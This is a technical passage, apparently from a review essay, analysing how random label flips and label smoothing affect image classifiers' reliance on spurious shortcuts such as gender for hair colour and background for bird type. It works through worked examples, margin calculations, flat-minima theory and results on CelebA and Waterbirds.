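Gender is most useful when the hair is hard to judge. Suppose the hair in a dim photograph has an appearance ten times as common among blond people as among others. By Bayes' rule, the odds of being blond rise tenfold, from 0.25 to 2.5 for a woman (a probability of 72%) and from 0.024 to 0.24 for a man (19%). The best guess is therefore "blond" for the woman and "not blond" for the man. A classifier that ignores gender has to use the odds for men and women combined, which rise from 0.15 to 1.5, so it labels both "blond" and is wrong about 81% of such men.

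With weaker evidence, say five to one, the same classifier answers "not blond" for everyone and is wrong about 56% of the women in such photographs. The classifier loses accuracy on men without blond hair and on blond women, the two groups for which the shortcut points to the right answer. These people outnumber those who benefit by 81 to 19 among the men in the first example and by 56 to 44 among the women in the second.

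The hair-colour result only partly fits this. If the flips had only made the classifier ignore gender, its accuracy on blond women should have fallen, but it seems to have risen. At least some of the 1.3-point loss therefore probably came from the shift towards predicting "blond".

A test set without the correlation should show no such loss of accuracy. In the Waterbirds test set, half of each bird type has the mismatched background, so the background doesn't help, and a classifier that stops using it should become more accurate on average. Other remedies show this pattern. In *HSFM*, which retrains only the last layer of a network, average accuracy rose from 91.0% to 93.0% on Waterbirds but fell from 96.0% to 93.8% on CelebA. Seo and colleagues' regulariser raised the Waterbirds average by 4.8 points. The flips didn't raise it, which suggests that they did little to reduce reliance on the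 background, or that the noise lowered accuracy about as much as it raised it.

The Waterbirds figures, however, seem inconsistent with each other. Since the test backgrounds are balanced, the average and unbiased accuracies for ERM imply an accuracy of 77.4% on waterbirds as a whole. If waterbirds on land are the worst group, at 52.3%, then accuracy for waterbirds on water would have to be 102.6%. If landbirds on water are the worst group instead, accuracy for landbirds on land would have to be even higher. Weighting the average by the training set's mix of groups avoids the contradiction, but only if landbirds do worse on land than on water. Perhaps each figure is the best value from a different epoch. Whatever the explanation, a change of half a point in this column doesn't mean much.

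Removing a shortcut can also reduce accuracy by changing which solution training arrives at. Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, analyse linear regression with more parameters than training examples, where many solutions fit the data perfectly. They show that removing a spurious feature can lower accuracy even when every label occurs equally often with every value of that feature, and that the new solution may rely more on another spurious feature. Their experiments on CelebA and on toxic comments support the analysis. Random flips don't remove the feature outright, as Khani and Liang do, but the result is still a reason to check all the groups after any such remedy, including groups defined by attributes nobody was worried about.

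### Results at different noise rates

Seo and colleagues tested four noise rates on hair-colour classification. They give no average accuracies for this test, so the loss of average accuracy at ρ = 0.1 or 0.4 is unknown. The last column follows from the other two accuracies if blond men are the group with the lowest accuracy.

| Noise rate ρ | Cobias | Worst-group accuracy | Unbiased accuracy | Mean of the other three groups |
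|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.435 | 53.2% | 84.1% | 94.4% |
| 0.1 | 0.362 | 65.7% | 87.3% | 94.5% |
| 0.2 | 0.286 | 66.9% | 87.8% | 94.8% |
| 0.4 | 0.209 | 60.6% | 86.1% | 94.6% |

Nearly all of the gain appears by ρ = 0.1. The further rise to 66.9% comes from about two more correct classifications among 180 blond men, too few to show which of the two rates is better. The fall to 60.6% at ρ = 0.4 is about eleven men, or 1.2 standard errors, which suggests a real decline but doesn't establish one. Unbiased accuracy also falls at ρ = 0.4, but this adds little evidence because the blond men account for almost all of the change.

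Cobias, which measures how much information the features contain about gender once hair colour is known, keeps falling as ρ increases. Raising ρ from 0.2 to 0.4 therefore makes the features look less biased, even though the classifier gets worse for the group the remedy was meant to help.

The likely reason is that Cobias has no term for how informative the features are about hair colour. It falls when a network discards information about gender and keeps information about hair colour, but also when the features become less informative about everything. In the extreme case, a network that gives every photograph the same features has a Cobias of zero and misclassifies every photograph in at least one group.

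At ρ = 0.4, some general loss of information is quite plausible. With two equally common classes, a label that is right 90% of the time carries 53% of the information in a correct label. This drops to 28% for a label that is right 80% of the time, and to 3% for one that is right 60% of the time. Redrawing the label each time an image appears makes up for much of this loss, but not all of it. At ρ = 0.4, about 10% of images that appear 50 times will have the wrong label in at least half of those appearances, so even redrawn labels don't identify their correct class. At ρ = 0.2, the proportion is two in a million.

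A falling Cobias does not by itself justify raising the noise rate further. Between noise rates of 0 and 0.2, Cobias falls while worst-group accuracy rises, as would be expected if the network were relying less on the shortcut. Above 0.2, the accuracy figures are needed to tell whether the network is relying less on the shortcut alone or on the hair as well.

### Choosing the noise rate without group labels

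Practitioners usually choose a setting like ρ by training with several values and keeping the one with the best average accuracy on validation images. On hair colour, this would almost certainly rule out the flips, even though they help the worst group. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* reports 182 blond men among the 19,867 images in the CelebA validation set, practically the same share as in the test set. If validation accuracy behaves like test accuracy, ρ = 0 beats ρ = 0.2 by about 1.3 points. The flips would also be ruled out on pale skin, the other CelebA task where they help. On smiling, they would be selected because they slightly raise average accuracy, although they do nothing for the worst group.

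This difficulty affects most remedies that claim to work without group labels. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) observes that many of them train without these labels but still use them on the validation set to tune their settings. *Just Train Twice* (2021), which trains a second network with extra weight on the first one's mistakes, explicitly assumes a small validation set with group labels. These validation labels matter a great deal. In *Unsupervised Concept Discovery Mitigates Spurious Correlations* (2024), several methods that infer groups did worse than ERM on CelebA when average validation accuracy was used to decide when to stop training.

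The problem can be hard to see on Waterbirds because half of its validation images have mismatched backgrounds, compared with 5% of its training images. Even plain average accuracy on the validation set therefore favours a classifier that ignores the background. *Out of Spuriousity* warns that tuning on this set gives information about the test distribution. A validation set split off from ordinary training data would not provide that information.

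There are ways to approximate the missing groups:

- *Take One Gram of Neural Features, Get Enhanced Group Robustness* (2022) sorts validation images into clusters found in the training set and uses these as pseudo-groups.
- *Learning Robust Classifiers with Self-Guided Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2024) detects attributes in the images, computes accuracy on the images that have each attribute, and takes the mean.
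- *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation* (2024) uses an already trained model to split each class into two parts, and selects by accuracy on the worst part. The share of minority images differed between the two parts by 28.7 percentage points on average.

Any of these could in principle be used to choose a noise rate, but none of the three papers tries it. They would probably be good enough to tell ρ = 0.1 from ρ = 0, where the gap was 12.5 points. They couldn't be used to decide between 0.1 and 0.2, because even the true group labels of 180 men are too few for that.

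Someone who does not know what the shortcut is might reasonably start at ρ = 0.1. That value gave most of the benefit on hair colour and lies within the range that helped against overfitting. Kim and colleagues' best rates for a ResNet-18 also correspond to values of ρ between about 0.04 and 0.18. Once they suspect a particular shortcut, they would do better to label a few hundred validation images by hand than to rely on this default.

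### Effects on predicted confidence

Flips also change a classifier's predicted probabilities, even where its predicted classes stay the same. If 20% of the labels are wrong at random, the average loss on an easy image is lowest when the classifier gives the correct class a probability of 80%. A higher probability raises the loss on the flipped labels more than it lowers the loss on the rest, so training does not favour larger margins beyond that point.

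At test time the labels are correct, so such a classifier is underconfident. On hair colour it would be right about 94% of the time while seldom reporting more than 80%. Anyone who sends predictions below 90% confidence to a human reviewer would have to review nearly everything. With two classes and a known ρ, there is a simple correction. If p is the probability of "blond" given the photograph, a classifier fitted to the flipped labels should report

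q = (1 − ρ)p + ρ(1 − p), so p = (q − ρ)/(1 − 2ρ).

At ρ = 0.2, a reported 80% becomes 100%, 65% becomes 75%, and 50% stays where it is. The correction never changes which class comes out ahead. It does assume that the network has learned the noisy probabilities accurately, and reports outside the range from 20% to 80% would need cutting off at 0 or 1. (Resampling by class distorts the probabilities as well, because the network trains as if half of all people were blond.)

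*Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (2026) lists label smoothing among the techniques that improve calibration, which is how closely reported probabilities match how often the classifier is right. Large networks are often overconfident, so softening their predictions slightly brings them closer to their true accuracy. A noise rate of 0.2 in a task with 5% errors goes well past that point, which leads to the underconfidence just described. Seo and colleagues report no calibration figures, so it is unknown how underconfident their classifiers were.

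Kim and colleagues tested a variant that uses the classifier's confidence to choose which labels to flip. It flips labels only on images where the classifier already gives the correct class a high enough probability (at least 37% with two classes). With a ResNet-18, it cut the CIFAR-10 error to 7.7%, compared with 8.0% for ordinary flips, and made little difference on CIFAR-100. On data with a strong shortcut, the images that pass this test early in training would mostly be those where the shortcut is right. The waterbirds on land would then keep their correct labels while the noise fell on the majority groups, which might weaken the shortcut with less loss of accuracy. This is a guess, because Kim and colleagues didn't test the variant on a dataset with a known shortcut.

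## What random flips do to the loss on average

Random flips limit how confident a classifier becomes, which may also explain why it relies less on a shortcut. Averaging a single image's loss over all the labels the flips could give it shows how they limit confidence.

### The same average loss as label smoothing

An image x with true label y keeps that label with probability 1 − ρ and gets each of the K − 1 wrong labels with probability ρ/(K − 1). Its expected loss is therefore

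(1 − ρ) ℓ(f(x), y) + ρ/(K − 1) · Σ ℓ(f(x), k), summed over the wrong classes k.

Classifiers usually train on cross-entropy, the negative log of the probability the classifier gives to the label. With this loss, the formula is exactly the loss for label smoothing with a soft label that puts 1 − ρ on the true class and ρ/(K − 1) on each of the others.

Label smoothing usually takes a weight α from the hard label and spreads it evenly over all K classes, including the true one. DisturbLabel uses the same convention. With two classes, this makes α twice ρ, so the ρ = 0.2 that Seo and colleagues used on hair colour corresponds to smoothing with α = 0.4.

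Xie and colleagues point out that the average parameter update is also the same for the two methods. Individual updates still scatter around that average, and this calculation leaves out any effects the scatter may have. It applies only to flips that are redrawn during training, because fixed flips don't average out over the epochs.

### A limit on the margin

With two classes, the logistic loss at margin m is ℓ(m) = log(1 + e⁻ᵐ). A flipped label reverses the sign of the margin, so the expected loss is

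(1 − ρ)ℓ(m) + ρℓ(−m) = ℓ(m) + ρm.

The right-hand side follows because ℓ(−m) = ℓ(m) + m. On average, then, flips add a penalty proportional to the margin.

| Margin | Clean loss | Expected loss at ρ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.974 | 0.874 |
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 1.39 | 0.223 | 0.500 |
| 3 | 0.049 | 0.649 |
| 6 | 0.002 | 1.202 |

The clean loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so it has no best margin. The expected loss with flips falls and then rises. Its slope is zero where 1/(1 + eᵐ) = ρ, which gives

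m = log((1 − ρ)/ρ).

This is 2.20 at ρ = 0.1, 1.39 at ρ = 0.2 and 0.41 at ρ = 0.4. At ρ = 0.2, an image with a margin of 6 costs more than one that the classifier gets slightly wrong. (With K classes, the best gap between the score for the true class and each other score is log((1 − ρ)(K − 1)/ρ), or 3.47 for the nine age brackets of FairFace.)

Flips also change the average factor by which an image moves the parameters, from 1/(1 + eᵐ) to 1/(1 + eᵐ) − ρ. An image that the shortcut classifies with a margin of 4 has almost no influence in standard training, but with flips it reduces the margin on average if ρ is above about 0.018.

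### A classifier with two features

A small invented example shows what this does to a shortcut. Suppose there are two classes, +1 and −1. The core feature always equals the label, and the shortcut equals the label in 95% of images. The classifier's score is w_core times the core feature plus w_short times the shortcut, so every image has one of two margins:

- w_core + w_short in the majority group, where the shortcut is right
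- w_core − w_short in the minority group, where it is wrong

With flips at ρ = 0.2, the expected loss is lowest when both margins are 1.39. The margins are equal only if w_short = 0, so the best classifier has w_core = 1.39 and ignores the shortcut.

Now take a classifier that already relies on the shortcut, with w_core = 1.25 and w_short = 1.75. Its margins are 3 in the majority group and −0.5 in the minority group, so it gets every minority image wrong. Gradient descent changes w_short in proportion to

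- 0.95 × 0.047 − 0.05 × 0.622 ≈ +0.014 without flips
- 0.95 × (0.047 − 0.2) − 0.05 × (0.622 − 0.2) ≈ −0.166 with flips.

Standard training therefore still strengthens the shortcut slightly, while training with flips weakens it more than ten times as fast. Flips also shrink w_core at first, because the quickest way to reduce an excessive majority margin is to reduce both weights. The initial change in w_core is about −0.124 with flips and +0.076 without. With flips, w_core later grows back to 1.39.

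Flips don't help the model learn the minority images any faster. In this example the two margins evolve independently, and flips reduce the upward push on the minority margin from 0.622 to 0.422. With very small training steps, the minority margin reaches zero after about 9 units of training time (learning rate times number of steps) without flips and about 14 with them. Flips reduce the shortcut weight by pulling the majority margin down, and if anything they delay the first correct answers on the minority group.

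The next table follows the same classifier from zero weights, again with very small steps.

| Training time | w_core and w_short, clean | Ratio w_short/w_core | w_core and w_short, flips | Ratio w_short/w_core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.64 and 1.20 | 0.73 | 0.80 and 0.54 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 3.70 and 1.52 | 0.41 | 1.28 and 0.11 | 0.08 |
| 1,000 | 6.06 and 1.49 | 0.25 | 1.39 and 0.00 | 0.00 |

The classifier learns the shortcut early with or without flips, and the ratios at time 10 are almost the same. After that, w_short stays near 1.5 in standard training while w_core slowly grows past it. With flips, w_short returns to zero. It does so slowly because the correction depends on the 5% of images that contradict the shortcut, so stopping early would lose most of the benefit.

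The ratio matters for new images in which the core feature is faint. Suppose a bird is partly hidden, leaving its core feature at 0.3 of its usual strength, and it stands on the wrong background. A classifier labels this image correctly only if its ratio is below 0.3. At time 100, only the classifier trained with flips does so, but by time 1,000 both do.

### Margin maximisation as a cause of shortcuts

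In the two-feature example, standard training eventually relies mainly on the core feature. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) shows that this can fail once the data also contains irrelevant detail. The argument starts from a known result about linear classifiers. If some linear classifier can separate the training data perfectly, gradient descent on the logistic loss converges to the direction of the max-margin solution, which has the smallest weights that give every training image a margin of at least 1.

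Their artificial data has a perfect core feature, a shortcut on a larger scale, and many dimensions of pure noise. Because of the larger scale, a small weight on the shortcut already produces a large margin. A model that relies on the shortcut has to fit the few examples that contradict it some other way, and it can use the noise to do so. Adding up the noise patterns of those examples gives weights that raise their margins in proportion to the number of dimensions d, but disturb the other examples only in proportion to √d. Memorising the exceptions this way can take smaller weights than using the core feature.

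Their first theorem shows that if fewer than a tenth of the training examples contradict the shortcut, and both the scale of the shortcut and d are large enough, then with high probability the max-margin solution depends more on the shortcut than on the core feature. The result doesn't require more parameters than training examples.

They also ran the experiment, with 1,000 training examples, 300 dimensions and a shortcut that was right 90% of the time in the training data but only 10% of the time in the test data. The linear classifier reached 100% accuracy in training but less than 40% in the test, and it still did no better than chance on the test data after 50,000 epochs. Its training loss by then was around 10⁻⁹, so training had not stalled.

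By the second theorem, a classifier that gives every training example the same margin must put all its weight on the core feature if there are fewer dimensions than training examples. Puli and colleagues therefore propose four "margin control" losses, each of which falls as the margin grows to a threshold and then rises. The expected loss under random label flips has the same shape.

The table gives worst-group accuracy for their four losses, averaged over two runs.

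| Dataset | Group labels on validation images | ERM | Range over the four losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, hair colour | yes | 72.8% | 79.4–82.8% |
| Waterbirds | yes | 70.8% | 75.9–80.5% |
| CelebA, hair colour | no | 57.5% | 70.3–76.7% |
| Waterbirds | no | 69.1% | 74.5–78.7% |

All four losses beat ERM in every row, including those where Puli and colleagues tuned the settings without group labels. But two runs is a small sample, and ERM's accuracy on CelebA had a standard deviation of 9.4 points in the first row. Idrissi and colleagues tuned plain ERM more extensively and got 85.5% on Waterbirds, more than any of the four losses.

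These results make it more plausible that limiting the margin helps, but none of the four losses is label smoothing or random flips. One of them adds λm² to the clean loss, where flips add ρm. With λ = 0.072, its best margin is also 1.39, but the two penalties differ on images that the classifier gets wrong. At a margin of −0.5, the squared penalty strengthens the upward push on the margin from 0.62 to 0.69, whereas flips weaken it to 0.42. Since these are often the minority images, the squared penalty looks like the better design, at least in this simple setting.

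The second theorem also doesn't extend to large networks. A network that can memorise its training set can give every image a margin of 1.39 in many ways. For example, it could classify most Waterbirds images by their background and memorise the 240 mismatched ones. Puli and colleagues acknowledge that equal margins no longer determine the solution then, and they rely on weight decay to select a good one.

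### No change under squared loss

The effect of flips on a linear classifier depends on the loss. With labels of +1 and −1 and the squared loss (f − y)², the expected loss under flips is

(1 − ρ)(f − y)² + ρ(f + y)² = (f − (1 − 2ρ)y)² + 4ρ(1 − ρ).

The last term is a constant, so the flips only shrink the target from y to (1 − 2ρ)y, which multiplies every weight of the best linear classifier by 1 − 2ρ. At ρ = 0.2, every weight falls to 60% of its former value, so the ratio of w_short to w_core and all the predicted classes stay the same. This remains true with weight decay.

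Random flips have a damping effect, as Xie and colleagues argued using linear regression with a squared loss. But on average, the damping is the same for the core feature and the shortcut.

Flips change the logistic loss more because, without them, it keeps falling as the margin grows. The squared loss already penalises margins above 1, so flips add little. Another useful control for the experiments on faces and birds would therefore be to train with a squared loss and no flips. If worst-group accuracy rose by as much as it does with flips, the limit on the margin would be enough to explain the improvement.

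### Imperfect core features

The two-feature example assumes that the core feature always identifies the label. If it doesn't, the shortcut adds information about the label, and the classifier with the lowest expected loss uses the shortcut with or without flips.

In Colored MNIST, colour matches the label in 85% of training images and shape in 75%, and the two are independent given the label. The best classifier for clean labels weights each feature by its log odds, 1.73 for colour and 1.10 for shape. With flips at ρ = 0.2, the best weights fall to 0.78 and 0.41, but the ratio of colour's weight to shape's rises from 1.58 to 1.92. When colour and shape disagree, the classifier follows colour in both cases.

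The photographic benchmarks come closer to the ideal, since a bird's body determines its label. Hair colour is a less clear case, because gender helps to predict it when the photograph is dim.

### Features that vary little within a class

Chidambaram and Ge (2024), in *For Better or For Worse?*, prove that label smoothing makes a linear classifier favour whichever feature varies least within a class. The classifier may therefore favour another feature even when the core feature predicts the label perfectly.

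The proof again uses the fact that, for a given average margin, the smoothed loss is lowest when every image has the same margin. This holds because the loss is strongly convex in the margin. A feature that is nearly constant within each class can give every image almost the same margin, and adding a more variable feature would spread the margins out. The theorem limits the total weight on the variable features to an amount proportional to the variance of the nearly constant ones. As that variance approaches zero, so does the weight on the variable features, however well they separate the classes.

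In the two-feature example, the core feature is constant within a class and the shortcut isn't, so the preference for equal margins favours the core feature. In photographs, the core feature can easily vary more than the shortcut. Gulls differ in posture, size and angle, while the water behind them may look much the same.

Adding some variation to the core feature changes the earlier result. Suppose its strength follows a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.2, while the shortcut is still right 95% of the time. Without flips, the best classifier has weights of 50 on the core feature and 2.9 on the shortcut, a shortcut-to-core ratio of 0.06. With flips at ρ = 0.2, the best weights are about 1.18 and 0.20, a ratio of 0.17, so the flips nearly triple the relative reliance on the shortcut. Standard training would take an extremely long time to reach a weight of 50, however,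 so training with flips could still do better in a run of ordinary length.

To test their theory, Chidambaram and Ge trained a linear classifier to distinguish aeroplanes from cars in CIFAR-10. They set the red value of the top-left pixel in the training images to +0.1 for one class and −0.1 for the other, but did not mark the test images. Label smoothing gave a high test error at every strength they tried, up to α = 0.75 (ρ = 0.375), and the weights showed that the classifier was relying on the pixel. Weight decay without smoothing gave a much lower test error at every setting above zero.

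Chidambaram and Ge found the same pattern with a two-layer network on handwritten digits, where each digit class had its own faint background colour and the test set swapped the colours between classes. Weight decay discourages the large weights needed to exploit such a weak signal, and they note that it wouldn't have succeeded with stronger colours.

These experiments show that smoothing can fail to remove a shortcut, but not that it makes one worse. Weight decay helped at every setting above zero, which implies that training with neither weight decay nor smoothing did badly too. The planted shortcuts also held for every training image, whereas 5% of the images in Waterbirds are mismatched. Those images make the background vary within each class, so the smoothed loss penalizes relying on it to some extent.

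### Later tests of label smoothing

Two later papers reported more favourable results. In *Impact of Label Noise on Learning Complex Features*, Vashisht, Kumar and colleagues (2024) trained small fully connected networks on Waterbirds with α = 0.2. With two classes, this corresponds to ρ = 0.1, the flip rate Seo and colleagues used on the same dataset. The table shows Vashisht and colleagues' means over ten runs.

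| Training backgrounds that match the bird | Smoothing α | Test accuracy, matching backgrounds | Test accuracy, mismatched backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0 | 84.1% | 44.4% |
| 95% | 0.2 | 83.4% | 49.1% |
| 100% | 0 | 85.2% | 38.5% |
| 100% | 0.2 | 84.4% | 43.5% |

Accuracy on mismatched backgrounds rose by about five points in both cases. The gain is around four times its standard error, but smoothing also made the runs much more variable, raising the standard deviation from less than 1 point to 3.6. Smoothing with α = 0.1 gave almost the same gain, so the exact strength doesn't seem to matter much.

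This test does not measure worst-group accuracy. The mismatched images combine 2,255 landbirds on water with only 642 waterbirds on land, so a classifier could improve overall while getting worse on the waterbirds. The networks were also very weak. They had 20 units per hidden layer and misclassified more than half of the mismatched birds, whereas answering "landbird" every time would have classified 78% correctly.

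Vashisht and colleagues also used artificial data in which one simple feature and several more complicated ones each determine the class. After standard training, scrambling the simple feature reduced accuracy to 50%, which is chance. After training with label smoothing, the same scrambling reduced accuracy only to 75%, so the network had also learned to use the other features.

*Label Smoothing is a Pragmatic Information Bottleneck* (Kudo, 2025) reports that label smoothing makes networks less sensitive to irrelevant or redundant parts of an image. An information bottleneck is an objective that trains a network to keep information about the label and discard as much other information about the image as possible. Kudo proves that label smoothing achieves the best trade-off between these two goals for the classifier's output if the network is flexible enough and identical training images always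 have the same label.

Kudo covered part of each CIFAR-10 photograph with a randomly chosen handwritten digit and trained a ResNet-56 to classify the photograph. With smoothing, the network's features contained much less information about the digit, but its accuracy on the photographs did not noticeably improve. However, the digit was a distraction that the network could not use as a shortcut, because it had no correlation with the label.

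The second experiment is closer to the problem of spurious correlations. Each image contained a complete handwritten digit and 12 random fragments of the same digit. The fragments help predict the label but are redundant for a network that can recognize the whole digit. Heat maps of the regions that influenced the prediction showed that a standard network used the fragments, while a network trained with α = 0.1 used only the complete digit.

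Both networks were about 98% accurate, and Kudo didn't test them on images with misleading fragments. The fragments also vary a lot between images, so the result could reflect a preference for features that vary little. A background that looks the same throughout a class might produce the opposite result.

### The mutual-information argument

Seo and colleagues offer a different theoretical argument, which compares how much information the flipped label Ỹ shares with the shortcut attribute Z and with the true label Y:

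R = I(Z;Ỹ)/I(Y;Ỹ).

For hair colour and gender on CelebA, they report R = 0.187 without flips and lower values at several noise rates. They take this as a sign that flips weaken the spurious correlation more than they weaken the label.

R depends only on the group counts and the noise rate, so it is easy to check. The values below were recalculated from the training counts that Idrissi and colleagues list, not taken from either paper. Those counts are 22,880 blond women, 1,387 blond men, 71,629 women without blond hair and 66,874 men without blond hair. In the last column, each class has half of the total weight, as in resampling by class.

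| Noise rate ρ | R, natural class sizes | R, balanced classes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.138 | 0.184 |
| 0.1 | 0.118 | 0.212 |
| 0.2 | 0.106 | 0.221 |
| approaching 0.5 | 0.094 | 0.230 |

R falls with natural class sizes, as Seo and colleagues describe, but rises with balanced classes. As ρ approaches 0.5, R approaches the squared correlation between hair colour and gender, which is lower than the starting value in the first case and higher in the second. The fall in R is therefore not a general property of label noise.

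Their starting value of 0.187 is close to the figure for balanced classes, which they did train on, but R should then have risen. The starting value and the reported fall therefore seem incompatible.

Even a reliable fall in R would not explain much. Fixed and redrawn flips at the same rate give the same expected R, yet Qiao and Low found that fixed flips made ERM rely more on the shortcut. R also contains no information about the images or the network, so it can't be used to tell whether a shortcut is easy or hard to learn.

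## What the randomness of the flips does during training

Xie and colleagues compared random flips with soft labels that give the same average update. The flips improved accuracy, while the soft labels made hardly any difference. Some of the benefit of flipping therefore probably comes from how individual updates vary around that average.

### Equal average updates, different solutions

This can happen even in a model with two parameters, u and v. Suppose the model's output for an image labelled +1 is the product uv, and training uses the squared loss ½(uv − ỹ)². At ρ = 0.2 the average label is 0.6. Training on that average label stops when uv = 0.6, which many pairs of values satisfy, such as 2 and 0.3, or about 0.775 each.

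With flips, the error r = ỹ − uv at such a point is 0.4 in 80% of steps and −1.6 in the other 20%. These average to zero, so the average update is zero too. But the algebra of a single step shows that each update multiplies u² − v² by

1 − η²r²,

where η is the learning rate. For small η this factor is below 1 whether r is positive or negative, so every step brings u and v closer together in size. At η = 0.01 the difference u² − v² halves about every 11,000 steps. A model that starts at 2 and 0.3 stays there for ever if it trains on the average label, but with flips it drifts to 0.775 and 0.775.

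The output is about 0.6 at both points, but its sensitivity to small changes in the parameters differs. Adding 0.1 to v changes the output by 0.2 at the first point and by about 0.08 at the second.

### A drift towards flat solutions

Large networks behave similarly near a perfect fit. Blanc, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process*, were the first to prove it. They studied SGD with a squared loss and fresh random noise on the labels, and showed that a perfect fit is stable only if no nearby perfect fit has a smaller value of

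(1/n) Σᵢ ‖∇f_θ(xᵢ)‖²,

the mean squared sensitivity of the network's outputs to its parameters. In the example above, this is u² + v², which falls from 4.09 to 1.2.

*Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers* (Damian, Ma and Lee, 2021) splits each update into three parts: the plain gradient descent step, the noise from drawing a mini-batch, and the noise from the labels. A rough version of the argument follows, where the label noise has variance σ² and each batch has B images.

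1. At a perfect fit, every image's gradient on its clean label is zero. The first two parts of the update therefore vanish, and only the label noise still moves the parameters.
2. This noise is largest in the directions in which the output is most sensitive. In those directions the loss also curves most steeply. The covariance of the noise is σ² times the Hessian H, the matrix that describes the curvature of the loss.
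3. In a direction with curvature h, the noise adds a variance of η²σ²h/B per step, while the slope of the loss pulls the parameters back at a rate of ηh. The two balance when the variance of the parameters is about ησ²/(2B). The curvature cancels, so the parameters wobble equally far in every curved direction.
4. A wobble of that size costs more where the loss is steep. Summed over all directions, it raises the mean loss by (ησ²/4B) · tr(H), where the trace tr(H) is the sum of the curvatures.

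SGD with label noise therefore behaves as if this last quantity were a penalty added to the loss. It moves slowly along the set of perfect fits towards flatter ones, where the curvature is lower. Doubling the learning rate doubles the penalty and doubling the batch size halves it. (At large learning rates the penalty also grows faster than the curvature itself.)

Blanc and colleagues could only prove that the parameters move a short distance, too short to change a network's predictions. Damian and colleagues removed that limit, but their theorem still assumes that the parameters start out fitting the training data almost perfectly.

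These derivations use a squared loss, but flips with a logistic loss follow the same pattern. At the margin where the expected loss is lowest, the curvature and the variance of the gradient with respect to the margin both equal ρ(1 − ρ), or 0.16 at ρ = 0.2. Label smoothing has the same best margin and the same curvature there, but it adds no noise, so once a network fits the soft labels perfectly, its weights stop changing.

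None of this affects a classifier that trains only its last layer. Such a classifier is linear, with score w·x, and the gradient of the score with respect to w is x for every w, so all perfect fits are equally flat. If flips act through flatness, they must do so by changing the features.

### Flat solutions in simple models

It is hard to tell from flatness alone what a network has learned, so Blanc and colleagues worked out three cases. In the first, a model had to reconstruct a 100 × 100 matrix of rank 5 (one built from five simple patterns) from 2,500 measurements. Training error soon reached zero with or without label noise. Test error stayed high without noise but eventually fell to zero with it. In the second, a two-layer network fitted a curve to 12 points. Without noise, the curves had unnecessary bends that depended on the random starting values, while with noise they were close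 to straight lines between neighbouring points. In the third, a network was trained on a single data point, and all the active hidden units ended up in at most two distinct states.

*Shape Matters* (HaoChen, Wei and colleagues, 2020) analysed a linear model in which each weight is built from squared parameters, such as w = u² − v². The true answer was sparse, meaning that it depended on only a few inputs. SGD with label noise recovered those inputs even though there were far more parameters than training examples. Ordinary mini-batch SGD stays stuck if it starts from a solution that fits the training data perfectly but generalises poorly, because its noise vanishes there.

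A short calculation explains the sparsity. For a weight w = u² − v² on a feature x, the output's squared sensitivity to u and v is 4(u² + v²)x². For a given w, this is smallest when u or v is zero, where it equals 4|w|x². Favoring flat solutions in this model therefore penalizes the absolute sizes of the weights, as does the lasso, a standard method for finding sparse linear models.

A very wide network with the usual random starting values is in the "lazy regime", where it can fit the training data while its parameters barely move, so it learns hardly any new features. Zhang and colleagues studied a network with two trainable layers and identified two phases of training with label noise. In the first phase, the noise makes the second-layer weights oscillate, which gradually shrinks the first-layer weights. This is the mechanism from the two-parameter example, with a large first-layer weight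 as u and a small second-layer weight as v. In the second phase, which begins once both layers are small, the first-layer weights turn towards the direction that predicts the labels.

The proof covers regression with a linear network and normally distributed inputs. For the second phase it also switches to plain gradient descent, so the noise contributes only the shrinking. Zhang and colleagues also saw first-layer weights shrink in a real image network, although they trained it on only 64 photographs. In another experiment, they removed increasing shares of the parameters from ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10. With the same share removed, networks trained with flips kept a higher accuracy than those trained without them, which suggests that they had concentrated what they learned in fewer parameters.

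### The effect of Adam

Seo and colleagues trained with Adam, but nearly all of this theory is about SGD. Adam divides each parameter's step by the typical size of that parameter's recent gradients, which changes how noise affects training. In *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness*, Li, Wen and Lyu (2025) found that under label noise, SGD drifts towards a low sum of curvatures, while Adam drifts towards a low sum of their square roots, Σ√H_jj, with one term for each parameter.

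For a given total curvature, the sum of square roots is smaller when the curvature is concentrated in fewer parameters. Two parameters with curvatures of 4 and 0 have the same total as two with curvatures of 2 and 2, but the sums of their square roots are 2 and 2.83 respectively. In the model with w = u² − v², Adam's penalty is the sum of √|w|, which favours sparse solutions more strongly than the sum of |w| does. Li and colleagues tested this with 10,000 inputs, of which only 50 mattered. Adam's test loss dropped suddenly towards zero at about 420 training examples, while SGD's improved more gradually as the training set grew.

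They also found that Adam did worse than SGD at reconstructing a low-rank matrix as a product of two or five smaller matrices, reaching a similar training error but a higher test error. A low-rank matrix is simple as a whole, but not because many individual parameters are near zero. It is hard to say which of these tasks a ResNet resembles more, since nobody expects a handful of individual parameters to encode the shape of a bird.

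The drift also probably had too little time to matter in the direct test. In the analysis, it takes on the order of 1/η² steps, or 100 million at the learning rate of 0.0001 that Seo and colleagues used. Their 50 epochs amount to about 32,000 steps on CelebA and fewer than 1,000 on Waterbirds. This comparison is rough because the theory leaves out constant factors, but the gap is very large. Li and colleagues also leave out weight decay, which the direct test used, and assume that Adam averages its squared gradients over a period that grows in proportion to 1/η². With the usual settings, that period is about 1,000 steps.

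### Flatness when the data contains a shortcut

None of these analyses studies data with a shortcut. Blanc and colleagues' general theorem holds for any training data, but it doesn't identify which features a flat solution uses. In the work on sparsity, the inputs are independent of one another and the label depends on a fixed set of them, so there is no second, misleading way to predict it. The two phases that Zhang and colleagues describe end with weights that match the rule behind the training labels, and their data contains only one such rule.

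One can compare the penalties by adding a shortcut to the simplest of these models, the one with w = u² − v². Suppose there are 1,000 training images and the shortcut, which is +1 or −1, matches the label in 950 of them. Each image also has a detail of strength 2 that no other image shares, so the model can memorise individual images. A perfect fit must give every image a score equal to its label.

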